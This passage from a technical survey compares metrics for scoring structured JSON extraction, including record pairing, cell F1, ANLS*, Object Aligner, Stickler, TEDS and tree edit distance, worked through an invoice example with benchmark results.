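Sun and colleagues leave the least reliable field out of the pairing. Each of their records has a target, an aspect, an opinion and a sentiment. From a complaint that a bag's zipper got stuck, for example, the model should extract the zipper, hardware quality, "got stuck" and negative. The exact start and end of the opinion phrase are partly a matter of taste, and small differences there could make the pairing unstable. The program therefore pairs records by the share of the other three fields that match:

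- similarity = (target matches + aspect matches + sentiment matches) / 3

The program checks the opinion only after it has paired the records, and the opinion must have a character-level F1 of at least 0.5 with the reference phrase. The opinion still counts toward the final score, but it can't affect which records the program compares.

This can create ties that the omitted field would have resolved. Suppose a review also complains that the zipper came loose. Both records then have the same target, aspect and sentiment, so the program has no basis for choosing between the two pairings. If it pairs "got stuck" with "came loose" and vice versa, both records fail even though the model extracted them correctly. Using the opinion only to break ties would avoid this.

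### Letting a language model align the records

All these measures work poorly when records are mostly free text. An annotator might describe a covenant as "debt may not exceed 3.5 times earnings", while the model writes "maximum leverage ratio of 3.50". The two phrases share almost no words, and a short record may have no other field to match on.

In Contextual AI's ExtractBench, Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to pair the records. The model receives both lists, the schema for one record and the rules for judging each field, and it returns the pairs, the missing records and the surplus records. The scorer then compares each field within a pair by that field's rule, such as exact equality for identifiers or a small tolerance for amounts. The model can pair two records whose key fields refer to the same thing even if other fields are wrong, and those errors still lower the score.

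The disadvantage is that the alignment is no longer exactly reproducible. The Hungarian algorithm guarantees the highest total for a given matrix, whereas a language model may miss a better pairing or pair the records differently on the next run. Ferguson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the judgments but report no test of how often repeated runs agree. A newer version of the model could also change the scores of old predictions, making results from different years hard to compare.

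Length is the other problem, because both lists have to fit into the model's input. The research papers in the benchmark average 309.5 list items each, mostly citations, and their reference JSON averages about 25,000 tokens. A prediction of similar length would double that. Ferguson and colleagues split large lists into batches, but a record and its partner can land in different batches. If each list has 300 records split into six batches of 50, covering every possible pair would take 36 calls, one for each combination of a reference batch and a predicted batch.

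One compromise is to have an algorithm pair the records and use the language model only to judge meaning. Liang and colleagues pair database rows by maximum-weight matching, another name for optimal assignment, and count text cells as equal if they are at least 90% similar. They then use GPT-4o to judge whether differently worded values mean the same thing. This keeps the pairing repeatable, but the right rows are still matched only if enough of their cells have similar wording. Ferguson and colleagues' software also lets users replace the language model with a different matcher.

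### Lists with thousands of records

Optimal assignment is fast for an invoice but not for a large register. If a model returns all 26,725 rows of the property register in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, the matrix has about 714 million cells, and the program has to fill them all before it can look for the best pairing.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by pairing identical rows first. Their program computes a hash, a short code, from all the values in a row and looks for the same hash in the other list. This takes one pass through each list. If the model extracts all but 500 rows perfectly, the matrix shrinks to 500 by 500, or 250,000 cells.

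The shortcut does not change their score, which depends only on the number of mismatched fields. Suppose that reference record r and predicted record p are identical, but a best pairing joins r with another prediction p′ and p with another reference r′. Swapping partners pairs r with p, which have no mismatches, and r′ with p′. If r′ and p′ differ in some field, at least one of them must also differ from the value that r and p share there, so the old pairing already had a mismatch in that field. The swap therefore never increases the total number of mismatches. The shortcut also settles ties in favor of exact matches, as in the example with the two bolt lines.

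The argument fails if the scorer accepts approximate values. For example, suppose each record holds a single number, the tolerance is 1, the references are 10 and 11, and the predictions are 11 and 12. Pairing the identical values first leaves 10 with 12, which is a mismatch. Pairing reference 10 with prediction 11 and reference 11 with prediction 12 gives two matches. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because they allow no numeric tolerance.

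The shortcut also does little when the same mistake affects every row. If a model drops the first digit of every account number, no two rows are identical and the full matrix remains. A program can still split the records into groups that share no values with each other and solve each group separately, since pairs with no value in common add nothing to the total. This works well for names and account numbers, but a field such as state or currency can connect almost the whole list, so the program may have to ignore such fields when it forms the groups. It then risks missing pairs that match only in those fields.

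## From matched pairs to one number: denominators, thresholds, nulls and nested lists

After pairing the records, a scorer still needs rules for what to count, how much to penalize a wrong value and what to divide by. These choices can reverse the ranking of two predictions even when every scorer produces the same pairs. On the invoice, some scorers give prediction (c), with the duplicated bolt line, a higher score than prediction (d), with the two exchanged prices, while another scores (c) lower than (d).

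### Counting cells

LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, published in July 2026, scores single values, which Zhang and colleagues call cells. An invoice number is one cell, and an invoice line with three fields is three cells. Once the program has paired the records, it calculates precision and recall from matching cells instead of matched records. F1 is then twice the number of matching cells divided by the total number of cells on both sides:

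| | Matching cells | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) R1 and R2 exchange places | 12 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (b) R1 is omitted | 9 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.857 |
| (c) R1 appears twice | 12 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 0.889 |
| (d) R3 and R4 exchange amounts | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0.833 |

A wrong value in a matched pair lowers both precision and recall, because its cell counts in both denominators. A gap between precision and recall therefore points to missing or surplus records rather than misread values.

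The gap between precision and recall is clear when systems cut long lists short. On documents of more than 50 pages, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had 94.0% precision but 78.6% recall. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had 71.2% and 33.7%. But a small gap doesn't mean that a system returned complete lists. Gemma 4 26B had 12.5% precision and 11.9% recall on the same documents. Zhang and colleagues give a document 0 on both measures if the system returns no usable JSON, so a complete failure produces no gap. Across the whole benchmark, Gemma failed in this way on 67 of 370 documents, mostly by running out of time.

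ExtractBench normalizes whitespace and converts eight common date formats to one, but otherwise almost every cell must match exactly, including capitalization. The text "1,000" does not match the number 1000, and "Volt" for "Bolt" gets no credit for that cell.

LlamaIndex also sells extraction software, and its LlamaExtract Agentic Plus ranks first with an F1 of 95.6%, ahead of Codex at 93.6%. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because the data and scoring code are public and no language model takes part in the scoring, but LlamaIndex chose the documents and the rules.

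### Dividing by everything on either side

Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2024), in *ANLS*, extend a measure from question answering to nested data. The letters stand for Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, and the asterisk in the new measure's name, ANLS*, sets it apart from the older one. It gives two strings a similarity of 1 minus their edit distance divided by the length of the longer string, and counts anything below 0.5 as 0. "Volt" for "Bolt" gets 0.75. The score of a whole prediction is:

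- ANLS* = s / l
- s = summed similarity of the paired leaves
- l = paired leaves + leaves only in the reference + leaves only in the prediction

The program computes s and l recursively. A record's s is the sum over its fields, and a list's s is the sum over its paired records. The length l adds up the same way, but also includes every leaf of an unpaired record. In (b), s is 9 and l is 12, so s/l is 0.75. In (c), s is 12 and l is 15, so s/l is 0.80.

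Object Aligner, the library that Drchal presents, counts records where ANLS* counts leaves:

- list score = summed similarity of the pairs / (pairs + missing records + surplus records)

A record's similarity is the average of its field scores, which a developer can weight. The developer must mark the list as unordered, because the library respects order by default, and can also tell it to ignore missing or surplus records. With the list marked as unordered and exact comparison of fields, the scores are:

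| | Cell F1 | ANLS* | Object Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) R1 is omitted | 0.857 | 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| (c) R1 appears twice | 0.889 | 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| (d) R3 and R4 exchange amounts | 0.833 | 0.93 | 3.33/4 = 0.833 |

Of these errors, cell F1 penalizes the exchanged prices most, while Object Aligner penalizes them least. This is because F1 in effect divides by the average size of the two sides, so an unpaired record adds only half its cells to the denominator, whereas Object Aligner and ANLS* add the whole record. If a team switches from F1 to either of these metrics, duplicates and omissions will lower its score more, even though the model hasn't changed.

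The score for (d) is 0.93 for a different reason. ANLS* compares numbers as strings, and changing "9.00" to "15.00" takes two edits in five characters, so each wrong price scores 0.6. If the program writes the numbers as "9" and "15", each price scores 0 and the total falls to 0.833. Peer and colleagues list the opposite failure among their edge cases, where 0.199999999 gets no credit against a reference of 0.2.

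Object Aligner's default for numbers is 1 / (1 + difference), which gives each wrong price in (d) a score of 0.14 and raises the total to 0.857. The score depends on the unit, so an error of 1 euro scores 0.5, but the same error expressed as 100 cents scores about 0.01. Drchal cautions that an intermediate score is not a literal fraction of correctness.

Object Aligner also leaves two items unpaired if their similarity is 0. If a model replaces the bolts with an invented line for nails that shares no field with them, the bolts are missing and the nails are surplus, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. If the nails have the same quantity as the bolts, the two lines become a pair with a similarity of 1/3, and the score jumps to 3.33/4, or 0.83. Cell F1 rises only from 0.75 to 0.83. The jump in Object Aligner's score occurs only with exact comparison, because the default rule for numbers never gives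 a similarity of exactly 0.

### A threshold for whole records

AWS Labs' *Hungarian Matching* documents Stickler, an open-source library that pairs records by total similarity and then accepts or rejects each pair as a whole. The default threshold is 0.7. Stickler compares the fields of accepted pairs one by one, but a rejected pair is a single error with no further detail. AWS Labs' *Classification Logic* gives the formulas, which for a list of records come to:

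- precision = accepted pairs / (accepted pairs + rejected pairs + surplus records)
- recall = accepted pairs / (accepted pairs + missing records)

Predictions (b) and (c) score 0.857 and 0.889, the same as under cell F1. In (d), the hinges and the paint each match their partners on two of three fields. With equal weights, each pair's similarity is 0.667, just under the threshold, so Stickler rejects both pairs and precision is 2/4. Recall is 2/2 because its denominator excludes rejected pairs, and F1 is 0.667. With a threshold of 0.65, Stickler would accept all four pairs and the record-level F1 would be 1.

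The threshold also changes the field results. At 0.7 they cover only the bolts and the washers, so the amount field looks perfect even though two of the four prices are wrong. At 0.65 they include both wrong amounts. To find out which fields the model misreads, a developer therefore also needs to look at the rejected pairs, which Stickler lists separately with their similarities.

In AWS Labs' example, Stickler compares three pairs of bank transactions using a similarity threshold of 0.8. The first pair scores 0.860. The second shares a transaction number but differs in description and amount, and scores 0.572. The third pairs a gas station with a restaurant and scores 0.124. Stickler rejects the last two and treats them alike, although one is a badly read transaction and the other pairs two unrelated ones. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so recall does not reflect the gas station's absence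 from the prediction. AWS Labs' *Understanding Results* describes an option that adds rejected pairs to the denominator of recall, which would lower it to 1/3.

Stickler's documentation is inconsistent about whether a poor pair counts as one error or two. AWS Labs' *Hungarian Matching for List[StructuredModel] A Complete Guide* reports tests in which lists of equal length produced only accepted and rejected pairs. With four reference records and two predicted ones, the test gave one accepted pair, one rejected pair and two missing records. But *Classification Logic* compares the reference colors red, blue and green with the predicted colors red, yellow, orange and blue, and counts green as missing and both yellow and orange as surplus. Under the guide's rule, green would form a rejected pair with either yellow or orange. F1 is 0.57 under *Classification Logic* and 0.67 under the guide, so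 comparing Stickler results requires knowing which rule the installed version follows.

### Fields that should be blank

Many forms leave most of their fields empty, so correctly returning null is part of the model's task. Scorers differ on whether to reward a correct null. Zhang and colleagues count it as a matching cell, and Object Aligner gives it a full field score. ANLS* skips a field inside a record if both the prediction and the reference are null. Stickler records it as correctly absent, which raises accuracy but doesn't affect precision, recall or F1.

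The difference is large on a sparse form, such as one with 20 fields of which 5 are filled in. One model might find 2 of the 5 values and return null for the other 18 fields, while another returns null for all 20.

| | Finds 2 of 5 values | Returns only nulls |
|---|---|---|
| Cell F1 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Object Aligner | 17/20 = 0.85 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| ANLS* | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Stickler F1 | 0.57 | 0 |

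Zhang and colleagues credit nulls because the characteristic mistake on dense forms is to invent a value for a blank field, and under their rule each invented value turns a correct cell into a wrong one. But the rule also lets a model that has extracted nothing get a respectable-looking score of 0.75, so results on sparse forms need the score of an all-null answer beside them.

A scorer needs rules for omitted fields and empty lists. ANLS*, Stickler and ExtractBench treat an omitted field as a null. In Drchal's published formula, if the reference lists a field as null and the prediction omits it, the field has no counterpart and scores 0, so the model should write out its nulls. ExtractBench gives no credit for a correctly empty list, because it has no cells. If the model invents four lines where the reference has none, their 12 cells lower only precision.

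### Lists inside records

Suppose that each invoice line also has a list of deliveries, and that each delivery is a record with a date and a quantity. The reference has two lines:

| | Fields | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Bolt, 10, 4.00 | (3 May, 6), (9 May, 4) |
| R2 | Washer, 20, 3.00 | (3 May, 20) |

The model puts the washers first and attaches the bolts' second delivery to them:

| | Fields | Deliveries |
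|---|---|---|
| P1 | Washer, 20, 3.00 | (3 May, 20), (9 May, 4) |
| P2 | Bolt, 10, 4.00 | (3 May, 6) |

To fill in one cell of the outer matrix, the program needs the similarity of two whole lines, and for that it has to pair their deliveries. It therefore solves a small assignment problem for every combination of a reference line and a predicted line. Object Aligner works this way. For R1 and P2, the three plain fields agree. One delivery has a perfect partner and one is missing, so the deliveries score 1/2. The similarity of the two lines is the average of the four fields, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. The other combinations follow in the same way:

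| | P1 Washer | P2 Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Bolt | 0.19 | 0.875 |
| R2 Washer | 0.875 | 0.125 |

R1 and P1 score above 0 as a pair because their 9 May deliveries are identical and their 3 May deliveries share a date. The best outer pairing still matches bolts with bolts and washers with washers, and the list scores 1.75/2, or 0.875.

The inner results matter most when two records have the same outer fields. If an invoice has two identical lines for bolts, one delivered in May and one in June, a matrix built only from the description, quantity and amount has a tie. Pairing the lines the wrong way would then make both deliveries look wrong.

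With 100 lines on each side, the program solves 10,000 inner problems before it starts on the outer one. Drchal expects this to remain manageable because nested lists are usually short.

A delivery under the wrong line costs twice as much as a wrong value might suggest. The program looks for its partner only inside the paired line, so the delivery is missing from the bolts and surplus among the washers. All three scorers therefore rate the misplaced delivery below a prediction that leaves it out altogether:

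| | Delivery under the wrong line | Delivery omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cell F1 | 20/24 = 0.83 | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| ANLS* | 10/14 = 0.71 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Object Aligner | 0.875 | 0.94 |

Whether that is fair depends on how the data is used. Someone adding up all deliveries for the month would prefer the misplaced record, while someone checking whether the bolts arrived would be misled by it. The misplacement also leaves precision and recall equal, at 10/12 each, so comparing them doesn't expose this error as it would a truncated list.

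Stickler adds a threshold at each level. According to AWS Labs' *Threshold-Gated Recursive Evaluation*, each type of record can have its own threshold, and Stickler does not examine the fields of a rejected pair. If it rejects a line because the description and amount are wrong, it leaves that line's deliveries out of the field results, even if they are all correct.

### What the average hides

Cell F1 and ANLS* weight every leaf equally, so large records dominate the score. If the bolts in the last example had 40 deliveries and the washers still had one, the bolt line would have 83 cells and the washer line 5. Object Aligner gives each line the same weight, and within a line the whole list of deliveries counts as much as the description.

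| What the model loses | Cell F1 | Object Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| The whole washer line | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| All 40 bolt deliveries | 0.17 | 0.875 |

Neither weighting suits every use. An accountant who pays by the line would find 0.97 far too high for an invoice with half its lines missing, and a warehouse manager would find 0.875 far too high for a prediction with almost no deliveries. Object Aligner lets the developer give the delivery field more weight, and a cell-based scorer can report the outer lines and the deliveries separately.

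The same problem arises between documents. Micro-averaging, which adds up the counts from all documents before dividing, lets the longest ones dominate the result. The largest reference in ExtractBench, a list of creditors in a bankruptcy, has 86,242 cells, about as many as 1,700 forms with 50 cells each. Zhang and colleagues therefore pool cells only within each document, then take an unweighted average of the document scores. Stickler also pools counts only within a result tree. AWS Labs' *Aggregate Metrics* describes each node as summing the counts of all the simple fields below it.

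A plain average over documents can also mislead, because the average F1 can't be calculated from the average precision and recall. On long documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall, which would give an F1 of about 40%, but its average F1 was 27.9%. A document with perfect precision and almost no recall raises the average precision but has an F1 near 0.

Failed documents can decide which system ranks first. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, averaged 87.1% over all 370 documents, but returned no usable output for 34 of them. Without those 34 zeros, its average rises to about 95.9%, slightly above the 95.6% of LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which completed every document. That comparison favors Claude Code, since most of its failures were on forms with very large schemas. Counting failures as 0 is the right choice for a buyer who needs every document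 processed, but LlamaExtract's resulting 8.5-point lead mostly reflects how often each system returned an answer rather than how well it read the documents it completed.

### Lists of plain values

ExtractBench treats a list of plain values inside a record, such as an event's participants, as one ordered cell. Returning Bob and Alice instead of Alice and Bob therefore scores the same as getting every name wrong.

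ANLS* and Stickler pair the values individually. Under ANLS*, the reversed list scores 1 and a list with one of two names missing scores 0.5. But each name then counts as a separate leaf, so a list of 20 names weighs as much as 20 other fields. ExtractBench's rule at least stops a long list of tags from outweighing the rest of the record.

A developer who needs order-free comparison in ExtractBench can change the schema so that each participant is an object with a single field, `name`. The program then treats the list as a list of records and pairs its members the same way it pairs invoice lines.

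### Records that refer to each other

An identifier can differ from the reference without being wrong, as in Drchal's renumbered staff list. Suppose the invoice JSON also lists two warehouses, numbered 1 for Leeds and 2 for York, and each of the four invoice lines names its warehouse by number. If a model numbers the warehouses 11 and 12 throughout, a scorer that compares numbers literally marks 6 of the 20 cells wrong, two in the warehouse list and four in the invoice lines, and gives the prediction 0.70.

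Object Aligner avoids this if the schema marks which field is the identifier and which fields refer to it. The program first pairs the warehouses by everything except their numbers, here by city. The pairs give it a mapping, 1 to 11 and 2 to 12. It then counts a reference as correct if it points to the mapped record. The identifier itself always gets full marks within a pair, so a record with few other fields gets a good part of its score automatically.

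Sometimes the other fields are not enough to tell two records apart, as in Drchal's example of a company with two engineers called Dave, one mentored by Alice and the other by Carol. The library separates them with Weisfeiler–Leman color refinement, which gives every record a label, then repeatedly updates it using the labels of linked records. After a few rounds, the two Daves have different labels. Pairs of records with matching labels then get a small tie-breaking bonus in the matrix.

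Drchal tested this on 100 generated datasets of people, companies and the links between them. Each had five copies that differed only in their identifiers. Object Aligner gave all 500 copies a score of 1. With the mapping switched off, so that the library compared identifiers literally, the same copies averaged 0.738. That average depends on how much of the data consists of identifiers and links, and these datasets contain many of both.

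A second test showed that literal comparison can also miss real errors. Drchal renumbered the records and then redirected up to eight links to the wrong record. Object Aligner's average fell from 1.00 to 0.93, but the literal score fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 because literal comparison already counted the links as wrong after the renumbering.

The mapping can still fail. Color refinement cannot tell some structures apart, such as one ring of six linked records and two rings of three. The library also cannot use links within a single list to pair the records in that list, as when each employee record names a manager from the same staff list. It then issues a warning and pairs the employees only by their other fields. Drchal suggests moving such links into a separate list, with one record for each employee and manager.

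## Tree edit distance and TEDS, ordered and unordered

Assignment-based scorers first pair the records and then compute a score from the pairs. Tree edit distance does both in one calculation. It treats the reference and predicted JSON as trees and finds the set of edits with the lowest total weight that turns the reference into the prediction. Those edits determine which records correspond, and the score is based on their total weight.

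### The invoice as a tree

The invoice becomes a tree with three levels. The root node represents the list and has four record nodes as children. Each record node has three leaves, each labeled with a field and its value, such as amount=9.00. That makes 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 nodes.

The University of Salzburg's *Compare your trees with ease*, a reference website on the subject, defines the tree edit distance as the lowest total cost of a sequence of node edits that transforms one tree into the other. There are three kinds of edit:

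- delete a node, whose children then move up to its parent
- insert a node, which may take over some of its new parent's children
- relabel a node

In the simplest version, every edit adds 1 to the distance. The smallest set of edits corresponds to a mapping between the nodes of the two trees. Reference nodes outside the mapping are deleted, predicted nodes outside it are inserted, and mapped nodes with different labels are relabeled. The mapping must be one-to-one, keep every node below its ancestors, and preserve left-to-right order.

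Prediction (a) swaps the bolts and the washers. The last rule prevents the program from mapping bolts to bolts and washers to washers, because the two pairs would cross. The program can instead relabel all six leaves in the first two records, which takes 6 edits, or delete the bolt record with its three leaves and reinsert it after the washers, which takes 8. Relabeling takes fewer edits, so the distance is 6.

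In prediction (b), the program deletes the four nodes of the missing bolt record, and the other three records match perfectly. Tree edit distance counts the gap once, wherever it occurs in the list, whereas flattening gave this prediction a value accuracy of 0. The duplicate in (c) adds four insertions and does not affect how the later records match.

### How a program finds the cheapest edits

The Zhang–Shasha algorithm, published in 1989, avoids trying every mapping by breaking the problem into smaller ones. It compares forests, which are rows of trees side by side, and always starts with the last tree in each row. Let F be the reference forest and v the root of its last tree, and let G and w be the same for the prediction. The cheapest edits must delete v, insert w or map v to w, so the distance between F and G is the smallest of three sums:

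- 1 + distance(F without v, G)
- 1 + distance(F, G without w)
- relabeling cost of v and w + distance(children of v, children of w) + distance(trees before v, trees before w)

In the first sum, removing v removes only that node, and its children take its place in the row. In the third sum, the subtrees below v and w form one smaller problem, and everything to their left forms another.

For (b), the calculation starts by matching the two list nodes, which adds nothing to the distance. That leaves four records to compare with three. The paint records come last on both sides and are identical, so mapping them also adds nothing. The same is true of the hinge and washer records. Only the bolt record is left, with nothing to match, and deleting it adds 4. To establish that this total is the smallest, the program also calculates the alternatives, storing each intermediate result in a table for reuse.

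### TEDS and what changes for JSON

The number of edits is hard to interpret by itself, since six edits are a lot for a short invoice and few for a long one. *Image-based table recognition* (Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes, 2019) introduced TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity, which divides the number of edits by the size of the larger tree. The paper also introduced PubTabNet, a dataset of 568,000 images of tables from scientific articles.

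- TEDS = 1 − tree edit distance / number of nodes in the larger tree

With a cost of 1 for every edit, the first four predictions score as follows:

| | Cheapest edits | Larger tree | TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) R1 and R2 exchange places | 6 relabelings | 17 | 0.647 |
| (b) R1 is omitted | 4 deletions | 17 | 0.765 |
| (c) R1 appears twice | 4 insertions | 21 | 0.810 |
| (d) R3 and R4 exchange amounts | 2 relabelings | 17 | 0.882 |

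The harmless change of order gets the lowest score, well below the prediction with two wrong prices. Reversing the whole list takes 12 relabelings and scores 0.294, the same score as four records in which all 12 values are wrong. Both scores stay above 0 because the list node and the four record nodes still match.

The original TEDS compares HTML tables, whose trees have nodes for the header, body, rows and cells. Each insertion or deletion adds 1 to the distance. Relabeling one cell as another adds 1 if they span different numbers of rows or columns. Otherwise it adds the edit distance between their texts, scaled to between 0 and 1, so a small misreading adds little.

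Zhong and colleagues tested TEDS by damaging correct tables and comparing it with an older metric, the F1 score on pairs of neighboring non-empty cells. When they moved 90% of the cells in the first row down and filled the space with empty cells, the older score was still nearly 80%, while TEDS fell by about 60%. When they changed 10% of the characters at random, the older score fell by more than 70%, but TEDS stayed at about 90%. These tests support using TEDS for misplaced cells and misread text, but they did not include reordering whole rows.

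That omission matters little for tables, where the model has to reproduce the row order. In a JSON invoice, the order of the lines may not matter, and the order of an object's fields never does, yet an ordered tree edit distance penalizes differences in both. If a model writes the quantity before the description in every record, each record needs two relabelings, and TEDS falls to 0.529 for a prediction that is equal to the reference. The program therefore has to sort the fields of every object before it builds the trees, using any rule as long as it is the same for the prediction and the reference.

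A JSON leaf's label includes its field name, so comparing the text of whole labels gives wrong values too much credit. The labels amount=4.00 and amount=3.00 differ in one of 11 characters, but their values differ in one of four. If a program compares only the values, and assigns a distance of 1 when the field names differ, the swap in (a) has a total distance of 3.5 instead of 6, and TEDS rises to 0.794. Most of the difference comes from the numbers, since 10 resembles 20 and 4.00 resembles 3.00.

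Papers also use the name TEDS for different calculations. *LIFT* (2026), which compares predicted tables with correct ones, divides the edit distance by the combined size of the two trees and counts any change to a string as one edit. Four records with 12 wrong values would score 0.647 under that formula instead of 0.294. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a dataset for extracting tables from whole pages and documents, describes a variant called TEDS-S, which ignores the text in the cells. A similar variant for JSON that ignored all values would give both (a) and (d) a score of 1.

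### Donut's version for receipts

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, used a related score for their document-reading model Donut. They wanted a measure that gives credit for partly correct text and also checks how the values are grouped, neither of which their field-level F1 did. Their formula is:

- score = max(0, 1 − distance(prediction, reference) / distance(empty tree, reference))

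The denominator in Donut's formula is the cost of building the reference tree from an empty one. On the 17-node tree with unit costs it is 17, whatever the model returns, so the omission in (b) and the duplicate in (c) both score 13/17, or 0.765. In TEDS, the duplicate scores higher because its extra nodes increase the denominator, which is the size of the larger tree. Donut's formula needs the maximum because a very long prediction can require more edits than the reference has nodes, which would make the score negative.

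In the released code for NAVER's *Donut* (2022), inserting or deleting a leaf value adds the number of characters in its text to the tree edit distance, and changing one text into another adds the edit distance between them. Field names and records are separate nodes that count for 1 each. The code sorts each object's fields by name length and then alphabetically, but leaves lists in the order the model wrote them.

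If the invoice stores its values as text, its edit distance from an empty tree is 60: 1 for the field `items`, 4 for the records, 12 for the field names and 43 for the characters. Omitting the bolts gives an edit distance of 14, so (b) scores 46/60, or 0.767.

Long values dominate this score. If a model returns "Washer, steel" for "Washer", the penalty is 7 points, one for each extra character. If it returns 9.00 instead of 4.00 for the bolts, the penalty is only 1 point, though an accountant would consider that error far worse. The code also drops empty values before it builds the trees, and its test for emptiness removes fields containing the number 0 but keeps those containing the text "0".

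### The same errors under different trees

Even with unit costs, the score depends on how the program turns JSON into a tree. *JEDI* (Hütter, Augsten and colleagues, 2022) presents an edit distance for finding near-duplicate JSON documents in databases. Its trees have separate nodes for objects, arrays, field names and values, and a program can rebuild the original JSON from them. The invoice then has 31 nodes: the outer object, the field name `items`, the array, four records, 12 field names and 12 values.

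The next table shows the results of applying the TEDS formula to both trees, along with the results of Donut's code. "Graded text" means that relabeling a value as a similar one adds less than 1 to the edit distance.

| | 17 nodes, unit costs | 17 nodes, graded text | 31 nodes, unit costs | Donut's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) R1 and R2 exchange places | 0.647 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.733 |
| (b) R1 is omitted | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.767 |
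| (c) R1 appears twice | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.767 |
| (d) R3 and R4 exchange amounts | 0.882 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.933 |

The swapped lines score lower than the omission in the 17-node tree, but higher in the 31-node tree. The swap still takes six relabelings in the larger tree, because the field names match and only the values change. Omitting a record requires seven deletions instead of four, because its three field names must also be deleted. A published tree edit score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tree and the edit costs.

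### Why unordered trees are harder

A program could avoid penalizing (a) by ignoring the left-to-right order of records. But finding the exact edit distance between unordered trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. JSON combines ordered arrays with unordered objects, and Hütter and colleagues proved that the unrestricted distance is NP-hard for this mixture too.

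The difficulty arises because deleting a record node leaves its values behind, and any combination of them can then be grouped under a newly inserted record node. The program would have to consider every way of regrouping values into records. The proof uses this freedom to encode a problem already known to be hard, in which one must choose sets from a collection of three-element sets so that every element occurs in exactly one chosen set.

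Regrouping would also be a poor way to score extraction. Suppose two records have 20 fields each, and a model swaps ten fields between them, which puts 20 values in the wrong record. Without restrictions, the program could delete the two record nodes, insert two new ones around the rearranged values, and count the whole error as only 4 edits.

Kaizhong Zhang's constrained edit distance solves both problems by requiring separate subtrees to map to separate subtrees. Values from one record can then no longer end up in two different records under the mapping, and the exchange costs 20 relabelings. Hütter and colleagues adopt the same rule for JSON. To compare a reference node v with a predicted node w, the program chooses the cheapest of three options:

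- map v to w, and match their children as cheaply as possible
- delete v and all but one of its children's subtrees, and compare the remaining one with w
- insert w and all but one of its children's subtrees, and compare v with the remaining one

In the first option, matching the children of an unordered node is essentially an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm can solve. Each cell of the matrix holds the distance between two subtrees, and an unmatched subtree adds the edit cost of deleting or inserting all its nodes. The constrained distance is therefore closely related to the recursive scorers described earlier, as Drchal points out for Object Aligner. The main difference is that the classical distance uses one set of edit costs for the whole tree, whereas Object Aligner lets a developer choose a weight and a comparison rule for each field.

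If the invoice's list is unordered, (a) needs no edits and scores 1. The scores for (b), (c) and (d) stay at 0.765, 0.810 and 0.882. But the user must specify that the list is unordered. The distance defined by Hütter and colleagues follows the JSON standard and treats every array as ordered, so it still counts six edits for (a).

Tree edit distance can also match two records that have nothing in common. If a model replaces the bolts with an invented line for nails, relabeling three values takes 3 edits, while deleting one record and inserting the other would take 8. The distance uses the smaller number, so the prediction scores 0.824. Leaving the bolts out altogether scores only 0.765. When every edit counts as 1, omitting a record with three fields adds 4 to the distance, while getting it completely wrong adds at most 3, even though the invented line is more likely to mislead someone who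 uses the data.

### Line items in any order

DeGange, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Document Intelligence Metrics for Visually Rich Document Evaluation*, measured how much a change from ordered to unordered comparison affects the scores of real systems. They started from Hierarchical Edit Distance (HED), which lets the fields within a line item change places but requires the line items themselves to stay in order. Their Unordered Hierarchical Edit Distance (UHED) pairs the line items by optimal assignment instead. Both report precision, recall and F1 between 0 and 1. On receipts from the CORD dataset, average F1 was:

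| | HED | UHED |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM, items grouped by probabilistic logic | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LayoutLM, items grouped by a simple rule | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| DeepCPCFG | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Microsoft Form Recognizer | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The two LayoutLM systems use the same model to label words and differ only in how they assemble those words into line items. The more elaborate method leads by 0.03 under HED, which counts order, but the two have the same average score under UHED, which ignores it. Someone comparing them only on HED might have chosen the more complex method even though it had no advantage in average score when order was ignored.

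Order may not explain the whole increase. Matching items regardless of order can also find a better match for an item with errors, so UHED can exceed HED even when the model keeps everything in order. An ordered metric should count a reordered item as both surplus and missing, so correcting that should raise both precision and recall. For LayoutLM with the simple rule, precision rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but recall only from 0.89 to 0.90. DeGange and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

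*PubTables-v2* applies the same combination to whole tables. In documents with several tables, it pairs each reference table with a predicted table so that the sum of their TEDS scores is as high as possible. The tables can therefore come in any order, but the order of rows within each table still affects its TEDS score.

### STED and the price of a missing record

*STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adapts tree edit distance to measure whether a language model returns similar JSON each time it gets the same request. Its measure, Semantic Tree Edit Distance (STED), compares field names and text by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so `user_name` and `userName` count as nearly the same field. Numeric values must match exactly. Changing one node into another adds a weighted sum of their structural and content differences to the distance.

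At each level of the tree, STED pairs the children with the Hungarian algorithm, regardless of their order, and calculates:

- STED = 1 − min(1, (d + 0.1 × difference in number of children) / larger number of children)

Here d is the total cost of the matched children. If the two lists have the same length, the second term is zero. If one list has an extra record, that record adds only 0.1 to the numerator, while a completely wrong record can add as much as 1.

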